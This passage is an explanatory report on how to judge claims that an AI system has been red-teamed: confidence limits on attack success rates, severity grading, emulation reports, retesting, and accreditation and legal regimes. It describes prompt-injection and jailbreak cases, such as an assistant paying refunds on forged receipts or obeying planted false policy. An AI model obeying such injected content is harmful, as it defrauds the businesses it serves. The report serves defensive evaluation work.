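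Missed successes raise the upper limit too. If nobody checks the records and the judge catches 90% of successes, the limit rises only from 0.30% to 0.33%. If it catches one in five, the limit is 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for AI agents that handle transactions and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The bank can't calculate a limit from a 0% result from such a judge until people have independently measured how often it misses successes.

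### Fifty templates in twenty variants

The calculation also assumed that the 1,000 attempts were independent, but the provider made them from 50 templates with 20 variants each. If the assistant resists one version of a maintenance-mode trick, it will probably resist the other 19, so testing those adds little information.

The standard adjustment for this in survey statistics is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965. For groups of *m* attempts whose results have correlation *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that the results for variants of a template are no more alike than those for any other attempts, and 1 means that the variants always succeed or fail together. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 ×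 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 attempts then carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 95 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

Correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

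Kaur (2026), who works for the security vendor APIsec, warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting the reduced number into the formula for independent attempts is only an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets each template have its own chance of success. With the same correlation, this model gives a limit of about 1.7% for the bank. If all variants of a template always had the same result, there would in effect be 50 attempts and the limit would be 5.8%. Under any of these assumptions, the limit is at least five times the figure for independent attempts.

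The provider can't tell from a clean run which assumption is right, because the correlation can't be estimated when every result is the same. The provider has to estimate it from earlier runs with some successes, or assume a high value to be safe.

The upper limit on an attack's success rate depends on whether you count attempts or scenarios, as test results in Anthropic's system card illustrate. Professional red-teamers attacked Claude Opus 5 in a browser with the product's strongest safeguards on. They made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and all of them failed. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. Counting scenarios gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The second calculation is safer because it doesn't assume that the ten attempts at a scenario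 are independent.

### How serious a finding is

CAISI's 57% average combined tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing files for ransom. An attack that made the agent download and run a malicious program was frequent and dangerous, but the average doesn't show this. For each finding, the bank needs to know what the attacker could do with it, what access it takes, what it costs and how reliably it works. The entries below are invented, except for the forged receipts, which come from the emulation.

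| Finding | Consequence | Access | Cost to the attacker | Reproducibility | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on a forged receipt | Up to $50 per claim until the account is frozen | Customer account | Minutes per claim | Paid seven times | High |
| Obeys a false policy in the internal library | False refunds to any customer | Employee's login | A job at the bank and a risk of prosecution | 10 of 10 | Medium |
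| Reveals when it refunds without a full check | Makes later fraud easier | Customer account | A few questions | 3 of 10 | Medium |
| Writes an insulting poem about the bank | Embarrassment if somebody posts it | Chat page | One message | 9 of 10 | Low |

The poem works three times as often as the question about refund rules, but it matters less. Reproducibility also needs to be read alongside the effort each attempt takes. An attack that works one time in 50 is easy to carry out if a script can send 50 messages in a minute, but nearly useless if each try requires a new account.

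"Reproducible" can mean that an attack works at least once in several tries or that it works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) separates these two measures. An attack with a 50% chance of success on each try has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of working all five times. A failed first attempt by the bank's engineers to reproduce a finding is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it.

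Severity can change even if the system doesn't. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking skills. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could discover it. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. It would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. At the bank, severity is more likely to rise, for instance when somebody posts a working refund trick on a forum.

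### Scale AI's two scores

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, companies and public bodies, grades findings. Graders score the user's request before they see the model's reply, because a dangerous reply makes the request look more sinister and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. The two scores together determine the finding's severity, from medium to critical. For example, a working attack tool is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

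This is a good way to grade misuse because two graders who disagree can see whether they disagree about the request or the reply. Graders also score the whole conversation, which catches attackers who ask for a tool in harmless-looking pieces. They count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Scale has studied such refusals in 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber-defence competition, according to Scale Labs.

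The published results, however, do not use the two scores. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 prompts to six models, and a language-model judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each reply was offensive and specific enough to act on. The model with the highest rate, whose weights anyone can download, broke the rules on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These rates do not distinguish critical findings from medium ones. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code.

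The gap between 44% and 1% is too large for ordinary judge error to explain. But 1% of 1,849 is about 18 replies, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100 could account for all of them. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures which of the two best models is safer.

The bank could ask what the attacker still needs after each result. A fraudster who has learned the refund exceptions still has to get a claim paid, while one who has received the refund needs nothing more. Scoring the request would help less, because a claim with a forged receipt looks like an honest customer's.

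### Reading an emulation report

An emulation report describes an attack path, and completing it once is enough to show that it exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their conditions on success rates. The testers who imitated refund fraudsters received $315, which shows that the fraud can work even if most attempts would fail. The bank should still check that the payments appear in its records, that the tested version is the one in use, and whether any steps needed help.

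The failed steps need to be read more cautiously. The assistant ignored hidden instructions in all 12 receipts that contained them. Even if those attempts were independent, 12 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. The testers moved on because plain forgeries worked, and they had not established that hidden instructions don't work.

If the team had never reached the money, the bank would have only weak evidence of safety. Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. To weigh a failed campaign, the bank needs to know how often such a team succeeds when a weakness exists. Kaur suggests measuring this on a system known to have the weakness, and the bank's trial with planted flaws gives a rough estimate.

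In that trial, Provider B found four of the six multi-step flaws. Suppose B then runs a campaign against the live assistant and fails, and the bank had beforehand put the chance that a path to the money existed at 50%. Out of 100 such cases, B would miss the path in about 17 of the 50 that had one, and would fail in all 50 that didn't. A path would exist in 17 of those 67 failed campaigns, or 25%. If B's true detection rate were only 27%, which the trial could not rule out, that share would be 42%. The failure should reassure the bank somewhat, but not enough to remove the cap on refunds.

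The reason for the failure also matters. Running out of time shows little, but if the team submitted 40 false claims and the tool rejected each one after checking the shop's records, the team has identified a control that works.

### Two summaries of one scan

Here are two invented summaries of the bank's scan, both based on the same record.

> The assistant withstood 96% of 1,000 attacks covering the OWASP Top 10. Overall risk: low.

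> The provider sent 50 attack templates, in 20 variants each, through the chat page of the test copy. Software flagged 40 conversations. A tester read all 40 and confirmed 17, of which 12 came from one template. In five of the 17, the assistant gave the same answer without an attack. Payment records show three refunds for false claims, one of them in a conversation that the software had not flagged. Any customer could repeat these claims, so the refund fault should be fixed first. The test did not cover uploads, memory between sessions or the response of fraud staff.

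The short version counts 23 false alarms as successful attacks, which makes the assistant look worse than it was, and leaves out the refunds, which makes it look better. A manager who read only that version would have no reason to repair anything. The bank can read the longer version in less than a minute and learn what to do next.

A terse scorecard can be easy to misread. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, a public page from a company that sells a scanner, rates Anthropic's model "Low Risk", with an average success rate of 0.65%. It lists 5,049 probes over three scans and 33 "Probes Passed". Since 33 is 0.65% of 5,049, "passed" evidently refers to attacks that got through, but a reader could take it to mean tests that the model passed. Before relying on the rating, a buyer would need to know what those 33 attacks achieved and whether the three scans repeated the same probes.

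### When a result expires

A successful attack remains a valid finding until somebody fixes its cause, but a clean result may stop being valid as soon as the system changes. Changing the model has the largest effect. Anthropic tested several of its models in the same browser product with the extra safeguards off, and attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model, so a company that swapped models could see no change in its results as long as the safeguards held.

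A new way of using tools can also change the results. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Rerunning old attacks is not enough after a model changes. In work published in January 2025, CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor did. The strongest old attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best one worked 81% of the time.

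| Change | What the bank should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The saved scan, then new attacks that adapt to the new model |
| New tool or higher refund limit | Every attack path that ends at that tool, with new severity ratings |
| New source of documents, or memory | Planted instructions through that source |
| Edited instructions or filter | The saved scan, plus a set of honest requests |
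| Newly published attack | That attack and several variants |
| No known change | A short scan at regular intervals, in case the model's supplier has changed something |

Raising the refund limit from $50 to $200 belongs in this table even though it changes no software. The testers' claims were for about $45, so nobody knows how the assistant or the fraud analysts would handle a $190 claim.

A retest also needs enough attempts. If an attack worked one time in ten before a repair, it would fail 20 times in a row 12% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The bank needs 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. For rarer faults, Kaur calculates that a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 independent prompts before the change and as many after it. For a fault that rare, it usually takes less work to check that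 the refund tool now rejects the false claim, whatever request the model sends.

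## What accreditation and law require today

A buyer who can't watch every test may want a third party to vouch for the testing. Several schemes and laws now cover AI testing, but most check a testing firm's procedures or an AI developer's documents. Few indicate how much attacking is enough. The main exception is the EU rules that require certain financial firms to undergo threat-led testing, which set a minimum length for the attack and minimum experience for the testers.

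### CREST's two AI accreditations

In 2026, CREST opened two AI schemes for testing providers, and their names are easy to confuse. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, opened on 28 July, assesses how a provider uses AI in its own work. Security Testing of AI, opened in late August, assesses whether a provider can test its customers' AI systems.

The July scheme adds two parts to CREST's existing standards. According to Simpson, one applies to the whole company and covers how it governs, oversees and discloses its use of AI. The other is an annex on penetration testing, meant to maintain quality when AI does part of the work. CREST says the aim is for AI to be used "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". The scheme is optional. A provider that opts in also needs CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing, because the annex is part of that standard.

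Ten firms had passed by 3 September, about five weeks after the launch. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass.

The August scheme comes closer to assessing what a buyer of AI red teaming wants to know. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST assesses a provider's technical expertise, its testers' competence, its methods and tools, its quality controls, how it identifies risks specific to AI, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The standard covers the whole AI system, including instructions, document retrieval, memory, tools and any other software that the AI's output affects. At the bank, that would include the upload page, the refund tool and the notes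 that the assistant writes for staff.

Applicants for the August scheme must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. A company that only sends prompts to chatbots would therefore have to show that it can also test ordinary software.

By 11 November, four firms had the August accreditation. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists them as Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from the UK, and Swarmnetics from Singapore. None of the four was among the first ten firms in the July scheme.

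A third CREST label, AI Charter signatory, involves no assessment. More than 100 organisations have signed the charter, a public promise to use AI responsibly, and some display a signatory's logo on their websites. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Infosecurity Magazine (*New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*) that the July accreditation, unlike voluntary agreements, falls under CREST's complaints and discipline processes.

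A buyer could confuse the schemes even if no one misleads them. Packetlabs, for example, is one of the first ten firms in the July scheme, and it also sells penetration tests of customers' AI systems, which that scheme does not cover. Its vice president of operations explains the difference clearly in *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity* (Kucinic). Another seller might put the July badge beside an advertisement for AI red teaming without explaining the difference.

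CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* lists separate standards for vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and threat-led penetration testing. A firm accredited only for vulnerability assessment could truthfully call itself "CREST-accredited" while selling a red-team exercise, so the buyer should ask for the exact name of the accreditation. CREST emails the standards to anyone who fills in a short form.

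### What a firm's accreditation leaves open

If Provider A, the cheaper of the bank's two bidders, held the August accreditation, the bank would know that CREST had found A capable of testing a whole AI system. But an accredited firm can sell a scan as well as a penetration test, so the accreditation wouldn't show whether A planned to test the whole system for $24,000, and A's proposal would still cover only the chat.

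A bank hiring a CREST-accredited firm would not know from the accreditation which testers it would get. CREST does not require individual testers to hold its qualifications. It looks at their skills, experience and any qualifications they have, and checks that the team as a whole has enough competent people.

The certification company Bureau Veritas similarly argues that quality marks validate organisations and certificates validate individuals, but that neither can guarantee the creativity, depth or completeness of a single test. It uses this argument to promote its own AI-assisted testing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the same objection applies to anything Bureau Veritas sells.

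Britain's CHECK scheme, for companies that test public bodies, covers the testing work itself in more detail. The NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* has separate parts on the company, the technical testing method and how to write reports. At the time of Knowles and colleagues' interview study, only CHECK included a review of finished reports. Reading a sample of reports is one of the few ways an outsider can notice that a firm with excellent procedures has delivered a scan labelled as something else.

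CREST's complaints process may help a buyer who notices this first. The buyer will need evidence, such as a contract that describes the work and logs of what the tester did. A bank that ordered only "an AI red team" would have little basis for a complaint.

The August accreditation is still a useful filter for buyers who can't judge testers themselves. An independent review of methods and staff should remove some firms that have only renamed their chatbot scan. But the accreditation is too new for anyone to know whether accredited firms find more flaws. Few firms had been accredited by November, so a buyer who insisted on it would exclude many good testers who had not yet applied.

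### The EU's duty to attack powerful models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The testing is part of a wider duty, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, to evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The duty has applied since August 2025, and another copy of *Article 55* records that the text has not changed since the EU adopted it.

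The Act gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing in its list of technical documents, but does not define it. It also does not set a required number of attempts, length of time or level of skill. The preamble accepts testing by the developer's own staff as well as by outsiders.

A fixed set of attacks would be hard to call state of the art by itself, given how many defences Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. A developer could still argue that it satisfies the rule because it is standardised and anyone can repeat it. The requirements to be standardised and state of the art are hard to meet together, since a good adaptive test depends on what the target does and so cannot follow a complete script. A standard could still specify the attacker's budget, access and goals and leave the individual attacks to the tester.

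This duty does little for the bank because it binds the company that develops the model, not a bank that builds an assistant on it. The developer might test thoroughly whether the model helps people make biological weapons and never consider whether an assistant pays refunds on forged receipts. A vendor that advertises "built on an AI Act-compliant model" is therefore giving the bank no information about the refund tool.

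The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators in most cases, with exceptions such as when they cannot find suitable ones. These criteria are better than a count of prompts because they tie testing to what an attacker could do, so stock prompts alone would not meet them if real misusers could do better.

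Developers can rely on the code to help demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not settle whether they have obeyed the law. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no "presumption of conformity". Only a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and then listed in its official journal, gives that presumption. If a company has followed such a standard, the authorities must assume that it complied with the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

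The European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

### High-risk systems and their missing standards

The Act sets different rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls "high-risk." Providers must make these systems resist attempts to manipulate their inputs or training data, and must test them against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. A system that assesses customers' creditworthiness is high-risk, but the bank's refund assistant probably isn't.

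These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A company that claims in December 2026 to have passed the Act's mandatory security test for high-risk systems is therefore citing a requirement that does not yet apply.

The amended dates also exempt any high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model. If the bank launched a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design, the new duties might not apply to it for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

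The EU gave late standards as one reason for the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, including the one on cybersecurity, which is the most likely to affect how companies test for attacks.

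A quality management standard can require a company to plan its tests, keep records and follow up on problems. That would help an auditor find out whether the bank had run a scan or a deeper test. But a company can meet these requirements with a weak test, and a certificate for its management system would not reveal the weakness.

For most of the sensitive uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the July amendment classifies assessors by the kinds of AI they may examine, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging types such as agents. A buyer shown an assessor's certificate can check whether the assessor's designation covers systems like the one on sale, but the codes don't prescribe attack methods.

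### A ban that turns on foreseeable attacks

A newer EU rule comes closer to describing an attacker. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put on the EU market AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them.

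According to the preamble to the amendment, "adequate" measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for people who try to get round them by foreseeable means that involve no significant technical modification. This is a rough threat model that includes a patient user who rewords requests and copies tricks from a forum, but apparently not an expert who retrains the model.

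A scan would be useful evidence here, especially if it includes current tricks for getting around safeguards. It could hardly be enough alone, because saved prompts don't test new wordings that an ordinary user might think of. Providers must also take reasonable corrective action when people find ways around the safeguards, so a clean scan will not protect a company that ignores later reports of misuse.

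Testers face legal risk themselves because producing sexual images of children is usually a crime, whatever the purpose. The preamble accepts red teaming to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law gives the tester a defence, which a company's written permission cannot create. The buyer and the provider need legal advice for each country involved before anyone sends a prompt.

### Voluntary guidance in Britain and Singapore

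The UK has no general law that requires adversarial testing of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers AI systems throughout their life, except those that academics build only for research. Under the code, developers should test systems before release and operators should test them before deployment. It recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI, but does not specify how deep the testing should go.

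The department also commissioned Sotiropoulos's guide to the code. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* notes that the code would form the basis of TS 104 223, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI. A provider may cite TS 104 223 in a proposal, but it is not one of the harmonised standards that bring a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, even though a European standards body publishes it.

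DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the UK's plans for assurance firms themselves. The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with the profession, through a code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance work needs. A contract could then name a qualified person, which would fill a gap in CREST's schemes. But the roadmap is a non-binding policy paper, and the government's website now marks it as published under a previous government, so ministers may no longer intend to carry out every part of it.

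Singapore's guidance is more practical. In 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, consulted on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of sensitive data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. It focused on testing the application customers use, which suits the bank better than testing the model alone.

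The starter kit's tests are meant as a baseline, so an automated scan could do much of what it recommends. A small company with a simple chatbot may reasonably run only these tests. The bank could use the kit to check for common failures, but it would still have to investigate forged receipts and its fraud analysts' behaviour separately. A provider that presents the kit as a complete red-team exercise overstates what it covers.

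### International standards

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still developing 42119-7, a document on AI red teaming that is part of a series on testing AI. If a provider claims to follow it, the buyer should ask which draft or edition, since a draft can change before publication.

Providers are more likely to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages AI. An auditor for that standard might check that the bank assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its controls. These checks are worthwhile, but none involves submitting a false refund claim, so the certificate is poor evidence that anyone has attacked the assistant.

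A red-teaming standard will not by itself lead to certificates for individual tests. Someone would also have to decide what counts as meeting the standard, examine completed tests, and act against firms that fall short.

### The White House Accord

The newest US commitments stem from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

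Outside auditors can confirm, without attacking anything themselves, that a company has a procedure, follows it and keeps records. Whether the Accord leads to deeper testing will depend partly on its minimum standards, which have not yet appeared. Until they do, a buyer cannot tell from "audited under the White House Accord" how hard anyone tried to break a model.

The Accord is also a voluntary commitment that applies only to the companies that signed it. It places no duty on the bank or the provider it hires.

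### Misleading claims about security

General law on misleading claims covers more companies than any of the AI rules. It applies to a chatbot maker that tells customers its product has been "red-teamed", and to a testing firm that sells a scan as weeks of attacks by experts. It doesn't define adequate testing, so a court or regulator would compare what the seller led people to believe with what the seller did.

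Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. An advertiser that refers to a particular kind of proof, such as a laboratory test, must have at least that level of proof. A company that advertises "six weeks of attacks by experts" after a weekend scan would have no defence on that point, although a vague claim such as "rigorously tested" is much harder to disprove.

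A company called Innovative Marketing ran online advertisements that pretended to scan people's computers, reported threats that no scan had found, and sold software to remove them. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ross*, a trial court ordered Kristy Ross, one of the company's executives, to pay more than $163 million jointly with other defendants, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in 2014. The case shows that individual managers can be personally liable for deceptive security claims.

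It was also an extreme case, because the scans were fake. An AI testing firm that runs a real scan and calls it red teaming could argue that the term has no settled meaning and cite the OWASP AI Exchange's broad use of it. That defence would be weaker if the firm had also promised to imitate a particular attacker or to spend 24 days on attacks.

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold software to dental practices and advertised that its encryption of patient data would help them meet health-privacy rules. The FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than advertised. In 2016 the company agreed to pay $250,000 to settle the case, so no court ruled on the facts. The case is still an example of the FTC acting on claims made to businesses as well as to private individuals.

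European law is clearest about unauthorised quality marks. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices treats displaying one as unfair in every case. But the directive protects consumers, so a bank misled by a testing firm would more likely rely on its contract or on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

Under the July amendment to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can fine a company under its supervision for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Such a company could be fined if the office asked how it tested its system and the company described a run of stock prompts as an imitation of likely attackers.

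### Who is bound, and whether a scan would do

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the purpose of each scheme or rule. Only the body responsible for that scheme or rule can give a binding answer.

| Scheme or rule | Who is bound | What is checked | Would a scan alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Firms that apply | Firm and its process for using AI | No, but accreditation does not show what a firm did on one job |
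| CREST Security Testing of AI | Firms that apply | Firm, staff competence and testing process | Unlikely, because the scope is the whole AI system, but one job may still be a scan |
| UK CHECK scheme | Member companies | Firm, testing process and reports | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of those models | Model, evaluation process and records | Unlikely, because the tools must reflect the state of the art |
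| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers that sign | Model and evaluation process | No, if realistic misusers could do better |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | System, process and records | Unclear until the cybersecurity standard appears |
| EU ban on abusive intimate images | Providers and users of AI systems | System's purpose, safeguards and use | No, though it can supply evidence |
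| EU threat-led testing | Certain financial firms | Live systems, defenders' response, testers and reports | No |
| UK AI cyber security code | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | System and process | Possibly, for a simple system |
| Singapore's starter kit | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | System | Largely, for the baseline tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek a certificate | Management process | It does not depend on one |
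| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | Unknown until the minimum standards appear |
| Law on misleading claims | Businesses that make the claims | Truth of the claim and the evidence for it | Yes, if the seller calls it a scan |

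## What a standard for red-team claims should contain

A company can say "our AI has been red teamed" after a weekend scan, and the claim is hard to dispute because nobody has settled how much attacking the phrase implies. A standard could settle this by setting rules for the service's name, the tester's competence, the method, the tester's performance on planted weaknesses, or the report's contents. A vendor could comply with any one of these rules and still test badly, though some rules make that harder than others.

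### The name

If "adversary emulation" had one agreed meaning, a buyer could order it by name, and a provider that delivered a scan instead would have made a plainly false claim. Knowles and colleagues recommended agreed definitions for conventional security tests.

A definition of red teaming is useful only if it excludes some kinds of testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, quotes a since-revoked US executive order that defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Running a set of stock prompts meets that definition. The order did not specify which flaws a test should look for, who should take part or what resources they need.

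A strict definition of "red teaming" would exclude people who use the term in good faith. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, want red teams to ask at the start of a project whether the problem needs AI. It would be more practical to leave the term loose and define narrower ones, such as AI scan, penetration test and adversary emulation. Vendors might try to avoid the defined terms by inventing a new one, such as "adversarial assurance". The standard could therefore require anyone who advertises a security test, under any name, to state which of the defined services it was.

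### The tester

Buyers who can't judge a tester's skill can at least check a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes tiered certificates for people who audit leading AI companies, with endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators take proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. A good evaluator should also recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion.

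A vendor can comply by having a certified expert sign off work that software or a trainee did. Brundage and colleagues anticipate a similar trick, in which a lead auditor fronts for a subcontractor. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A standard should also require the report to state what each person worked on and for how many days. Some of the necessary knowledge may have nothing to do with AI. The bank's testers, for example, need to know how people forge receipts.

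### The method

A fixed method makes results easier to compare and inspect. If every provider had to try the same 200 planted instructions on the upload page, a regulator could compare their results directly. But developers could train their systems against those 200, and a provider could run them all in an afternoon and test nothing else.

NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a standard for testing AI and does not expect it to prescribe particular methods, because the field is changing too fast. Brundage and colleagues want a fixed sequence of work, from agreeing the scope to reporting, but would let auditors choose their own measurements and widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. They warn that rigid rules can turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies seek out lenient auditors and let auditors cut corners.

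A standard could avoid much of this by specifying the resources of the attacker being imitated and letting the testers choose the attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests such specifications for AI laboratories. They might cover the testers' expertise, the team's size, the length of the exercise, initial access to internal code and how complex the malware may be. The proposal is aimed at laboratories that fear the most capable attackers, so its testers might start with an employee's password and full knowledge of the system. The bank's version would be more modest, with three testers, six weeks, a few customer accounts and no inside help. A provider could still waste the six weeks, and rules about resources would not reveal it.

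### Performance on planted weaknesses

A trial with planted flaws measures whether testers find flaws, whereas the other rules can only make them more likely to do so. Providers could game the trial, as they could the bank's own, but this would be harder if a standards body ran it and kept changing the flaws.

Another problem is that a provider could train its testers' AI agents on the trial. The organisers can add distinctive "canary" data to the trial material, which would let them check later whether a model has trained on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend this precaution for auditors' test sets.

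Brundage and colleagues also mention having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A standards body could do this with a random sample of finished red-team jobs. Providers could not prepare, because they would not know which jobs the body would choose. However, the body would need a frozen copy of each system. The two teams might also get different results partly by chance. The body would have to pay for two tests of the same system, so it could afford to check only a few.

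### The report

Rules about a report's contents are much easier to enforce, because anyone with the report can see whether something is missing. But software can fill in most of a template. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automatically turns attacks into findings. Each finding has a severity rating, a score, the prompt and reply as evidence, and labels from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and Google lists. It also links to the full conversation, which is more than many reports offer. A provider could still use such a platform to produce a complete-looking report after a shallow test.

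A standard can make it harder to present a scan as adversary emulation by requiring facts that a scan doesn't produce, such as what help the testers received, what they planned but never tried, and whether the defenders noticed them. A dishonest provider could invent these details, but specific false statements are much easier to disprove than a claim like "rigorously tested".

### A working model from finance

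STAR-FS is a British scheme for simulated attacks on financial firms. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* sets out the minimum contents of the tester's report. Providers may adapt the format but must give at least as much detail.

The report opens with two summaries. The first, for the board, is one or two pages in plain language. It covers the scope, timeline and limitations, and compares how well the firm detects and responds to attacks with what the tester would expect of a firm of its type. The second, for the firm's technology leaders, covers the underlying causes and identifies which repairs are urgent.

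A table then lists every scenario the two sides agreed on, so a provider can't leave out one that went badly. Each entry shows whether the testers achieved the objective fully, partly or not at all, and what help the firm gave them. If they fell short, they also explain which defences would have to fail for the attack to succeed. The entry for the bank's refund fraud emulation would read "achieved", with a note that the bank supplied one of the three accounts.

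A second table covers the systems the testers targeted. It records whether the testers could read data, change it or stop the service, along with the evidence and an assessment of whether the defenders noticed.

The report then rates each finding for impact and for "speed of impact", which reflects how easily an attacker could cause the damage. The Bank of England gives little weight to likelihood, because it assumes disruptions will happen. The two highest speed ratings require that the testers succeeded without the firm's help. At the bank, the rating depends on whether the testers could have succeeded without the third account, and they would have to explain that judgement.

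For each scenario, the report also contains a diagram of the attack path, a list of actions with their results, and a table of ATT&CK techniques marked "success", "failed" or "not tried". At the bank, hidden instructions in receipts would count as "failed" and the approach to the support desk as "not tried", because the testers reached their target without it. An ordinary findings list doesn't show which techniques were not tried, so a reader might assume that the support desk had resisted an attack.

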